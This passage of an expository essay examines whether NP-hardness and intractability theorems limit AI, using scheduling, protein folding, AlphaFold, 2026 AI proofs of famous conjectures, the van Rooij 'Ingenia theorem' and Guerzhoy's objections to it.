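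Programs have also succeeded at games that are somewhat more like politics. In poker and Stratego, players hide information from each other. The program Libratus beat leading poker professionals in 2017, and DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego in 2022. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, exchanging messages with human players, and finished in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than once. These games still have fixed rules and clear scores, so they are only modest evidence about real politics.

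If political events are as hard to predict as the student thinks, human politicians can't predict them accurately either. A machine would gain an advantage by predicting them somewhat better, as Dana did by seeing one move further than Carl. But the advantage could be much smaller than in chess if outcomes depend mostly on chance, or if the people who have the useful information won't share it.

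## The formal problem and the actual task

A board game has exact rules, so a theorem about n-by-n chess is at least a theorem about chess. Most tasks don't have exact rules, so before theorists can prove anything about scheduling repairs or designing a drug, they have to choose a precise mathematical problem to stand for the task. A hardness theorem applies only to that problem, which is called the formalization. Premise 1 of the hardness argument is that the theorem also applies to the task itself. This is an error unless someone shows that the task shares whatever makes the formal problem hard.

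### One task, several formal problems

Suppose a garage has one mechanic and wants its customers to get their cars back as early as possible on average. If all the cars are there at opening time and the owner knows how long each repair takes, the mechanic should do the repairs in order from shortest to longest. Whenever a longer repair comes right before a shorter one, swapping them lowers the average wait.

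Now suppose the cars arrive during the day, at times the owner knows in advance, and the mechanic must finish any repair once it has begun. A five-hour repair is waiting at opening time and a one-hour repair arrives an hour later. If the mechanic starts the long repair at once, the cars are finished 5 and 6 hours after opening. If he waits an hour and does the short repair first, they are finished 2 and 7 hours after opening, which is earlier on average. With many cars there are many such choices, each affecting the others, and finding the schedule with the earliest average finishing time is NP-hard.

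If the mechanic may interrupt a repair and come back to it, the problem is easy again. The best rule is to always work on the car with the least repair time remaining, which here finishes the cars after 2 and 6 hours. The mechanic doesn't need to know when later cars will arrive. But if some customers' waiting time counts more than others', finding the best schedule is NP-hard again.

| When the cars arrive | Interruptions allowed | All customers count equally | Difficulty |
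|---|---|---|---|
| All at opening time | no | yes | easy: shortest repair first |
| During the day, at known times | no | yes | NP-hard |
| During the day | yes | yes | easy: least remaining work first |
| During the day, at known times | yes | no | NP-hard |

A real garage fits none of these rows exactly. The mechanic can interrupt an oil change but not a gearbox repair, and the owner can ask a customer to come at a different time. Someone could call the garage's task NP-hard by citing the second row, or easy by citing the third.

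### How a task can differ from its formalization

A formal problem usually includes every input that fits its definition, while a task may produce only some of them. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, have to fit a program's variables into a few fast storage slots called registers. Two variables in use at the same time can't share a register. Gregory Chaitin and colleagues showed in 1981 that this amounts to coloring a network so that linked points get different colors, and that any network can arise from some program, so the problem is NP-complete. In the mid-2000s several groups noticed that many compilers already rewrote programs so that each variable got its value in only one place. Programs in this form produce only networks of a special type, which an algorithm can color optimally in polynomial time. Choosing which variables to move to slower memory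 when the registers run out is still NP-hard.

A formal problem also requires an answer for every instance, whereas an agent can often decline an instance or make up its own. OpenAI's release of October 2026 includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the example y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. A teacher who needs a solvable equation for an exam can choose those values first and write the equation around them. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but a programmer who needs a program that stops can write one whose loops count down from a fixed number.

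Many formal problems also fix the available information at the start, while an agent can ask a question, run an experiment, or act and observe the result. The extra information can make a search much shorter. A lock with ten dials, each with ten digits, has 10¹⁰ combinations, and a thief who learns nothing until the whole combination is right may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 100 tries are enough.

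Observing the results of its actions can help a planner a great deal. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that when actions have uncertain results, deciding whether any plan reaches a goal with a given probability is EXPTIME-complete, even for a planner that always sees what has happened. FF-Replan, the best performer in a 2004 competition for programs that plan under this kind of uncertainty, ignored the probabilities. It planned as though every result were certain and made a new plan whenever something unexpected happened. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux later objected that many of the competition's problems let a planner recover from bad luck. Replanning can't help after a mistake that makes the goal unreachable.

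The other common difference is stored knowledge. In a formal problem, an algorithm has only its fixed instructions to apply to each instance. A carmaker whose website must tell buyers which options fit together faces a version of SAT, but the rules stay the same for months. It can spend a night turning them into a diagram, then use the diagram to answer each buyer in time proportional to the diagram's size. This doesn't always help, because some sets of rules have only enormous diagrams. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that no polynomial-size store of knowledge could make SAT easy on every formula unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, which most theorists think very unlikely. Their result doesn't limit what a carmaker can store about its own cars, because that store doesn't have to work for every formula.

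These differences can also make the actual task harder. Real mechanics don't know how long a repair will take until they open the hood, so the garage's task can be harder than any problem in the table. Showing that a formalization differs from the task is therefore only the first step in showing that the task is easier.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which living things use about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen used chemicals to unfold an enzyme and found that the chain folded back by itself once he removed them. He concluded that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, and that the natural shape is the most stable one, with the lowest free energy.

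Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a protein chain can't find its folded shape by trying every possible shape. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, there are 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At ten trillion shapes per second, the search would take about 10²⁷ years, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

To study the search mathematically, theorists use a drastic simplification that Ken Dill introduced in the 1980s. Each amino acid is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a grid, with one amino acid at each point it occupies, and consecutive amino acids sit on neighboring points. A shape scores one point for every two H's that are neighbors on the grid but not along the chain, and the shape with the most points has the lowest energy. Here are two ways of folding the chain HPHPPH, with numbers to show the order along the chain:

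```
First fold        Second fold
H1  P2  H3        H1  H6  P5
H6  P5  P4        P2  H3  P4
```

The first fold scores one point, because H1 touches H6. The second scores two, the highest score possible for this chain, because H6 touches both H1 and H3. On a flat grid this chain has 36 shapes, not counting rotations and mirror images. Each additional amino acid multiplies the number by roughly 2.6, so a chain of 100 has more than 10⁴¹ shapes.

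In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding a chain's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional one. Berger and Leighton converted each instance of a packing problem into a chain that can fold so that its H's fill a perfect cube exactly when the items fit into the bins.

People drew two conclusions from such theorems that do not follow. Ron Unger and John Moult, who had proved a similar theorem about another grid model in 1993, inferred that folding in nature could not be a search for the lowest-energy shape. But the theorem allows for natural chains to be among those whose lowest-energy shape is easy to reach. Evolution gives some reason to expect this, since cells break down many chains that fail to fold, and an organism whose essential proteins tangled would die. A laboratory-made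 chain that encoded a difficult packing problem would have no special means of reaching its lowest-energy shape, and would probably settle into another shape or clump together with other chains.

Unger and Moult's conclusion may still be true of some proteins for other reasons. One bacterial enzyme, alpha-lytic protease, folds only with the help of an extra segment, which it then cuts off. The finished enzyme is less stable than the unfolded chain, but it lasts because it unfolds very slowly. An exact solution to the minimum-energy problem would therefore give the wrong shape for this protein.

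The other mistaken conclusion was that accurate prediction was infeasible. Before it was achieved, people who doubted that an AI could gain power quickly sometimes cited protein folding as a computation that would delay the AI, because most models of folding are NP-hard.

Moult helped to start CASP, the contest that settled the matter. Every two years since 1994, its organizers have given entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their true positions. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was about 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant.

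AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without searching for the one with the lowest energy. It first looks up related proteins in other species. If position 80 has a small amino acid wherever position 12 has a large one, and vice versa, the two positions probably touch, since a larger amino acid at one leaves less room at the other. The network combines many such clues with what it learned in training from about 170,000 known shapes. Its developers reported that accuracy fell sharply when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, which we would expect if the network depends on knowledge that the formal problem leaves out.

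By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. After the 2024 CASP round, the assessors reported that the entrants had not missed the overall fold of any protein domain, which is a section of chain that folds as a unit. They still found errors in irregular stretches and in parts that change shape when proteins bind to one another. These results don't conflict with Berger and Leighton's theorem, because AlphaFold does not solve packing problems quickly, and biologists do not need it to.

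An agent that wants to build something out of proteins has an even easier task, because it can choose the sequence. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in 1981 that designers only need to find some chains whose folding they can predict, even if they can't predict how natural proteins fold. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory did this with Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape not seen in nature. Its measured structure closely matched the design.

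### Proof search

Mathematics seems a better case for the defender, because its formal version is unusually close to the actual task. Gödel asked whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, and in a formal system with exact rules of proof, this question is NP-complete. It is in NP because a computer can check a proof line by line. It is NP-hard because we can translate any logical formula into the statement "this formula has a satisfying assignment", which has a short proof exactly when such an assignment exists, since we can prove it by writing the assignment down and checking it. With no limit on length, no algorithm can decide whether a statement has a proof.

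If hardness of this kind kept machines from doing much better than people, we should see it in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems went from solving their first fairly well-known open problem to solving the most famous one in exactly six months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start to May, when OpenAI resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, Anthropic's Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem (Howlett, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

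The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. In the version that Aaronson (2026) gives in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to n differs by at most about √n from what one would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. OpenAI's October release had already reduced the possible error to about n^(7/8). For n = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, the possible error is then 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

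Alpöge's proof has 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Even if each line held only one yes-or-no choice, exhaustive search would have 2 to the power 17.4 million candidates to try, a number with more than five million digits. Checking the proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs confirmed the proof.

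The cost of these results varied enormously, so far as the companies have reported it.

| Result | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | 10,000 AI agents, with 88 hours to find a proof and 17 more to write it in Lean |
| Average result in OpenAI's October release | computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Core algorithm of Anthropic's refutation of the ETH, October | 14 million tokens |
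| Riemann hypothesis, November | not disclosed |

The figures for Navier–Stokes, a problem about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, come from TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) and from OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The October average is from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

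Leech and colleagues put the October cost, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each result actually cost about eleven times as much. That would still be less than a mathematician's salary for a month or two in many countries. Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

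### Why these proofs are consistent with P ≠ NP

A fast method for the formal problem must find a short proof whenever one exists and answer "no" whenever none does. OpenAI's model did neither: it produced nothing on about nine problems in ten, and nobody required it to show that those problems have no short proofs. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. The model would be a failure as an algorithm for an NP-complete problem, but it still gave mathematicians a few hundred theorems.

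The real task also lacked the formal problem's length limit, so Alpöge and Claude could write a proof of any length. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument massively, so the shortest proof may need far fewer than 17.4 million lines. Accepting a long proof does not always make the search easier, but here it gave Claude freedom that the formal problem does not allow.

Famous conjectures are also an unusual sample of statements. Mathematicians care about them because they connect to existing theory, which then suggests ways to prove them. Alpöge's note, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the new proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis in which objects resembling polynomials replace whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude first combined two ideas in a simplified setting. Alpöge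 then found the corresponding situation for whole numbers, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him. They started with 167 years of earlier work on the problem and a good idea of where to look.

Other true statements have far shorter proofs that may be far harder to find. Suppose someone secretly multiplies two 300-digit primes, one of which begins with a 7, and publishes only the product. The statement "this number has a 300-digit factor that begins with a 7" can be proved in a paragraph by writing down the factor and doing the division. But no theory suggests what the factor is, and every such number is a new problem. Much modern encryption relies on the difficulty of this factoring problem, and according to Basu and Sabin, no AI had publicly shown by late November that it could break that encryption. A machine can therefore prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be unable to prove a fact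 about a 600-digit number whose proof fits in a paragraph.

The 2026 proofs are no evidence that P = NP, but they count against the hardness argument. If finding proofs really worked like exhaustive search, a thousand times as much computing power would add about ten bits to the longest proof a machine could find. Progress from the Erdős conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis in six months is impossible to explain on that model. Anthropic tackled the Riemann hypothesis with computers it already had. Williams recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 book, had imagined an AI turning the solar system into computing hardware to do so.

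A defender can cite Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), which objects that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power the proof took, though this is central to what an individual could achieve with AI. The amount is also central to premise 5, since a very large figure would suggest that each further advance will take a lot of computing power. The October figures make that less likely for ordinary open problems, but they can't settle the question for the hardest ones.

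It is also unclear how far ahead of people the machines were. Alpöge, an expert, chose the approach, and another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a separate proof without AI. Masullo says his draft, which is more than 900 pages long, is far from ready. If it is right, people were close to the same theorem at about the same time. But there is no human counterpart to the October release, in which one model produced results on hundreds of problems across most areas of mathematics, using a few hours of computing on each.

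The more serious doubt is whether success in mathematics carries over to other tasks. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including the design of better AI. Williams thinks these abilities may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics in Lean, like a board game, gives a model fast and reliable feedback, which few other tasks do. This doubt is reasonable, but it concerns feedback and training, and complexity theory doesn't support it.

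Even in mathematics, solving the formal problem can fall short of the actual task. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's September proof about fluids appears to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a loophole in the official problem statement. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean volunteers guarded against this sort of gap. Experts had already examined the library's statement of the hypothesis, and the volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that the new proof proved exactly that statement.

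### What would show that a task inherits the hardness

The defender can complain that the critic's objection is too convenient. Whenever a machine succeeds at a task with an NP-hard formalization, the critic replies that theorists formalized the wrong problem. If the critic can always give this reply, no hardness theorem could ever be evidence about a real task.

The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the defender, who can call any task easy once a machine has mastered it. Both sides need to say in advance what would count as evidence.

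The best evidence that real instances can be hard would be a reduction whose output looks like them. Berger and Leighton's chains encode packing problems, and no known cell makes them. Suppose someone translated hard formulas into exam timetables and mixed them with real timetables from universities. If neither experienced schedulers nor a trained classifier could tell the two apart, we would have good reason to think real timetables can be as hard as the formulas. If either could, an agent might be able to use the differences as a shortcut.

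It would also help to show that the problem stays hard when its formalization changes. The garage's problem fails this test because it becomes easy when interruptions are allowed. A defender could drop each constraint that practitioners are willing to relax, one at a time, and report which versions remain NP-hard. The versions tested should also include ones that allow a slightly worse answer or exclude inputs that never arise.

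A theorem about a task should also help to predict where agents have trouble. In 1998 Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker compared small proteins and found that folding speed depended mainly on whether the parts that touch in the finished shape are close together along the chain. Length explained little, although the number of shapes in the grid model grows exponentially with length, which might suggest that longer proteins fold much more slowly. The grid theorems did not predict this pattern, a sign more than twenty years before AlphaFold 2 that they were a poor guide to natural folding.

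A critic who says that the real task differs from the formal problem should name a feature of the task that the formal problem leaves out and point to a method that uses it, as AlphaFold uses related sequences and Alpöge and Claude used Stepanov's argument. Nobody has publicly named such a feature for a 600-digit product of two secret primes, chosen at random by someone who makes no mistakes, and the apparent difficulty of the formal problem is a good guide to the difficulty of that task.

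## The claim that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed version of the hardness argument about building an AI. It claims to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, even under ideal conditions. Unlike Naam and Adams, the paper defines the task exactly and gives a reduction. But the proof concerns learning in general and does not show that learning from human behavior is one of the hard cases.

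### The tractable cognition thesis

The argument grew out of the use of complexity theory to test theories of the mind. Cognitive scientists often describe an ability, such as vision or planning, as a mathematical problem that specifies the correct output for each input. People see and plan within seconds, so a theory that implies they are solving an NP-hard problem is probably wrong. This is the tractable cognition thesis. In her doctoral dissertation, *Tractable cognition*, Iris van Rooij distinguishes two versions. The more common one, the P-Cognition thesis, is that the mind computes only functions computable in polynomial time.

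Around 1990, for example, John Tsotsos modeled visual search as looking for a group of pixels that matches a target. If the viewer can't use the target to guide the search, the problem is NP-complete, because any group of pixels might be the right one. If the viewer can use it, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the image. Tsotsos concluded that human vision can't work from the image alone.

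In *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, Besold and Robere (2013) discuss the objection that brains are finite, while hardness theorems are about inputs of unlimited size. They reply that complexity theory is a tool for studying how resource requirements grow with input size, and that we should read a hardness result as a limit on the size of instance that a finite system can solve comfortably. On this reading, the P-Cognition thesis means that people can comfortably solve instances up to some nontrivial size, which depends on the problem.

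The reply is reasonable when every known method takes about 2ⁿ steps and people handle large inputs. But an NP-hardness proof doesn't specify the input size at which a problem becomes impractical to solve, so the thesis is a rule of thumb for rejecting theories rather than a theorem about brains.

Van Rooij's own version, the FPT-Cognition thesis, is more permissive. FPT stands for "fixed-parameter tractable". The thesis allows a running time of f(k) × nᶜ, where c is a constant, k is some feature of the input that stays small in everyday life, and f may grow exponentially. An example is vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every link in a network. Suppose we want to know whether ten points are enough for a network with a million links. Any point with more than ten links must be one of the ten, because otherwise we would have to choose all of its neighbors. Once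 we have chosen every such point, each of the others touches at most ten links, so if more than 100 links are still uncovered, the answer is no. Otherwise, we pick an uncovered link, try each of its two ends in turn, and repeat, which gives at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

Besold and Robere point out that every fixed-parameter tractable problem has a procedure that shrinks its instances in this way. They compare the procedure to how people simplify a complicated problem before solving it, and propose that AI researchers require their models to be fixed-parameter tractable too.

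An NP-hard theory can also be right about every input that people encounter. Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, calls such a theory an overgeneralization if it is NP-hard only because it also covers other inputs. The remedy is to restrict the inputs until the problem becomes tractable, as happened with register allocation in compilers. The 2024 paper has this difficulty with overgeneralization.

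### AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning, and they make the task as easy as they can. Ingenia can draw error-free examples at will, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist.

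In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behavior is a string of m bits. B is the set of all such behaviors, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. The distribution D determines how often each pair of situation and behavior comes up. Given access to examples from D and a maximum program length K, Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than K, such that

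> the probability that A(s) is in B_s is at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The first term, |B_s|/|B|, is the success rate of a program that picks behaviors at random. The second, ε(n), is the advantage over chance, and it only has to be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. The learning method can fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success, δ(n), is also non-negligible.

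This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviors, ten of which are humanlike in any given situation, so that random choice is right 1 percent of the time. With n = 1,000 and an advantage of 1/n, the program must be right 1.1 percent of the time. If δ is also 1/n, Ingenia's method has to produce such a program only once in 1,000 attempts. This problem is called AI-by-Learning.

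### The Ingenia theorem

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which every input x is a string of n bits and every answer y is a single bit. The solver can draw examples from some distribution and knows that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right answer, or
- no program of length at most k is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

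With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the best program in the second case beats a coin flip by at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which no test could detect. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that even when the two cases are this far apart, no fast algorithm can always tell which one holds, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would tell the two cases apart:

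1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to the method, with x as the situation, y as the behavior and K = k.
2. Test the program that comes back on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin flip, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that no program beats chance.

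If a perfect program exists, each attempt has a non-negligible chance of finding a program that beats a coin flip. With δ = 1/1,000, for instance, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is about 1 in 22,000. If no program beats chance, the method can't return one that does, and enough testing rules out a lucky score. About 25 million test examples per program would reliably distinguish a success rate of 50.1 percent from one of 50 percent. The numbers of attempts and test examples are large but grow only polynomially with n, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time if the method does.

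A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore contradict Hirahara's theorem. This result, called the Ingenia theorem, rests on the same unproved assumption as Hirahara's.

### Conclusions about present AI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any attempt to scale machine learning up to situations of human complexity will consume astronomical resources. In their view, an AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a substantial part of one, such as language or reasoning. Building the parts separately would not avoid the problem, because a fast way to build and join them would also be a fast way to build the whole, which their conclusion rules out.

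"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" acknowledges that many people find existing systems impressively human. It calls these systems "decoys", whose behavior is wrong in exponentially many situations, and says that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This makes the conclusion hard to check, because if an AI passes a test, defenders of the conclusion can always say that the test was too weak.

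Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly concerned with psychology. Some researchers have proposed using AI systems as models of human thought, or even as substitutes for people in experiments, which van Rooij and colleagues think distorts our picture of the mind. They oppose what they call "makeism", roughly the belief that building cognition is enough to explain it. A psychologist could share this concern without accepting the theorem, since a program might imitate people well and still work differently inside.

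The paper also argues against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. It says that anyone who makes this claim must have a procedure that provably finds such an AI in a realistic time. That standard is too strict, because engineers reasonably expect SAT solvers to succeed on the next chip design without a proof that they will.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In November 2024 Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, published a reply. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the letter D stands for two different things in the paper. The objection goes like this:

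1. In the informal claim, D is one particular distribution, that of situations and human behaviors.
2. In the proof, D comes from an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. It can be any distribution from which an efficient program can draw examples.
3. A method that learns from human examples need not work on those other distributions, so it need not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and no contradiction follows.
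4. The proof does go through if AI-by-Learning requires a method that works for every such distribution, which is how the paper's appendix defines it.
5. But then the theorem is only that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable rule from examples. Theorists have known this in outline since the 1980s, and it is not about people in particular.

Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio. The proof doesn't depend on the behaviors being human, so we could replace them with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The same proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do so well in 2012. The proof would also show that it is intractable to learn whether an image is darker or brighter than average gray, which is a trivial task.

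Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. The formula might have only two literals in each clause, and a fast algorithm exists for all such formulas.

The definition only requires a program to beat chance, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the behaviors are typed replies of up to 100 characters. Nearly all strings of that length are gibberish, so a random one is almost never something a person would type. A program that always types "I don't know" gives a reply that a person might give in many situations, so it beats chance by a wide margin. AI-by-Learning, as van Rooij and colleagues define it, is therefore easy for human behavior. They write that existing AI systems fail to meet even this low standard, which can't be right if a program that always gives the same reply meets it.

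The authors also describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and other advantages that real engineers lack. Guerzhoy answers that these advantages make the task easier, but requiring the method to handle every distribution may make it harder, so the result is not a lower bound.

### Barriers to repairing the proof

Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions from which an efficient program can draw examples. This restriction is natural if human thought is efficient computation, since human behavior is then one of these distributions. But they also include infinitely many that look nothing like human behavior, such as ones in which the reply is a scrambled version of the situation. The hard cases could all be among those that don't resemble human behavior.

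To repair the proof, someone would have to translate a hard problem into learning from human behavior itself. The first of two main barriers Guerzhoy sees is that this requires a mathematical definition of "human-like". Human behavior has a lot of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. Nobody has a definition that captures all this, and without one nobody can prove that the output of a translation belongs to the right distribution. One could instead claim that human behavior is almost arbitrary, but Guerzhoy notes that the paper doesn't prove this, and it seems false.

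The second barrier is that learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions about what kind of rule to expect. Without any such assumption, a learner can't generalize from examples. If a rule assigns yes or no arbitrarily to every string of 1,000 bits, the answers for some strings give no information about the rest. But if the learner assumes that the answer depends on just one bit, there are only 2,000 candidate rules, one for each bit and one for its opposite. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so twenty examples are almost always enough. The network that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same small patterns everywhere in the image, a bias that suits photographs.

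A proof of intractability would have to show that no inductive bias makes human behavior easy to learn. Taken literally, this is impossible for a single fixed distribution. The paper accepts that some program behaves as people do, so one possible "learning method" ignores its examples and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but a theorem about every possible method has to cover it.

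Guerzhoy considers another repair, finding some part of human behavior that is unlearnable. For example, people can use pen and paper to scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from the results. But if the data include the intermediate steps, the rule may be easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, learning is impossible, but another person without the key would fail too, so an AI wouldn't need to succeed to reach the human level.

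### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a detailed answer. Van Rooij and Guest restated the result for psychologists that year in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, without addressing the objection. In a Radboud University news item about the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* (2026), van Rooij says companies could spend astronomical resources on training and still not "even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

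In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) praises van Rooij and colleagues for stating their claim formally in the 2024 paper, which let others find the exact step where it fails. This is seldom possible with arguments about the limits of AI. He classifies the claim as one about learnability, meaning that a computer could run a human-level program but could not learn one from a feasible amount of data. Many other skeptical arguments are also of this type.

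Guerzhoy also offers a new version of the objection that evolution produced human brains. If P ≠ NP makes producing them intractable, then evolution succeeded by an exponentially lucky accident, and he would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. A simpler explanation is that producing them was never intractable. Unlike Ingenia, evolution also did not have to match a given record of behavior, so its success doesn't directly refute a claim about learning from examples.

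A related claim is that finding the true theory of some part of the mind is intractable, even with unlimited data. *Automating the practice of science* (2025) treats this as a possible obstacle to automating research. But the paper also argues that it may be possible to automate a kind of thinking without understanding it, since airplanes fly without flapping their wings, and language models write coherent text although scientists don't fully understand how people produce language.

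The airplane example is also relevant to the Ingenia theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" together, but their formal problem is only about being human-like. Predicting which move Carlsen will make in a chess position is a different task from beating him, and Stockfish can beat him without predicting his moves. Even if nobody could build a good imitation of a person, someone might still build a machine that was much more capable than people and behaved very differently.

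### Earlier theorems about training neural networks

Theorists proved that machine learning is hard long before it worked well. In the late 1980s Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given neural network can reproduce a given list of examples for some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest then showed in 1988 that this is true even for a network with three units, two of which feed into the third.

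Their proof starts from a puzzle about seating. Each of n people must go into one of two rooms, and there is a list of groups whose members must not all end up in the same room. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. To turn the puzzle into a training problem, we give the network one input for each person and require these answers:

- yes when every input is 0,
- no when exactly one input is 1,
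- yes when the inputs that are 1 correspond to one of the listed groups.

Each of the first two units stands for a room and switches on if the sum of its weighted inputs is above −1/2. In the simplest version of the proof, the third unit outputs yes only when both of the others are on. Suppose there are three people and two listed groups, one with persons 1 and 2 and the other with persons 2 and 3. Putting person 2 in a room alone solves the puzzle. The unit for the room with persons 1 and 3 gets the weights −1, 3 and −1, and the unit for the other room gets 3, −1 and 3.

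| Inputs | Total in the first unit | Total in the second unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, on | 0, on | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | −1, off | 3, on | no |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3, on | −1, off | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | −1, off | 3, on | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2, on | 2, on | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2, on | 2, on | yes |

If persons 1 and 3 must also be apart, the puzzle has no solution, and no weights give all the required answers. In general, such weights exist exactly when a valid seating exists.

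The difficulty disappears if the network can have more units. With one unit per person, we can give each unit a weight of −1 for its own person and n for everyone else, and the network then fits every list of examples this translation can produce. The theorem is about fitting the examples with two units, and an engineer has no reason to insist on two. Blum and Rivest took their result to show the importance of choosing a suitable network and input encoding.

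Training neural networks has succeeded despite the hardness results, largely because engineers don't require the best possible weights. They use networks with far more weights than they need to fit the data, and adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Modern networks also use a different kind of unit, but theorists have proved similar hardness results for it, so the change doesn't explain the success.

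Learning also depends on the data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on 50,000 small photographs after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks memorized the random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. With the true labels, one of the same networks classified about 89 percent of new photographs correctly. So large networks can fit almost anything, but they learn something useful only if the data have a structure that suits them. A theorem about every possible distribution has to cover cases like the randomly labeled photographs.

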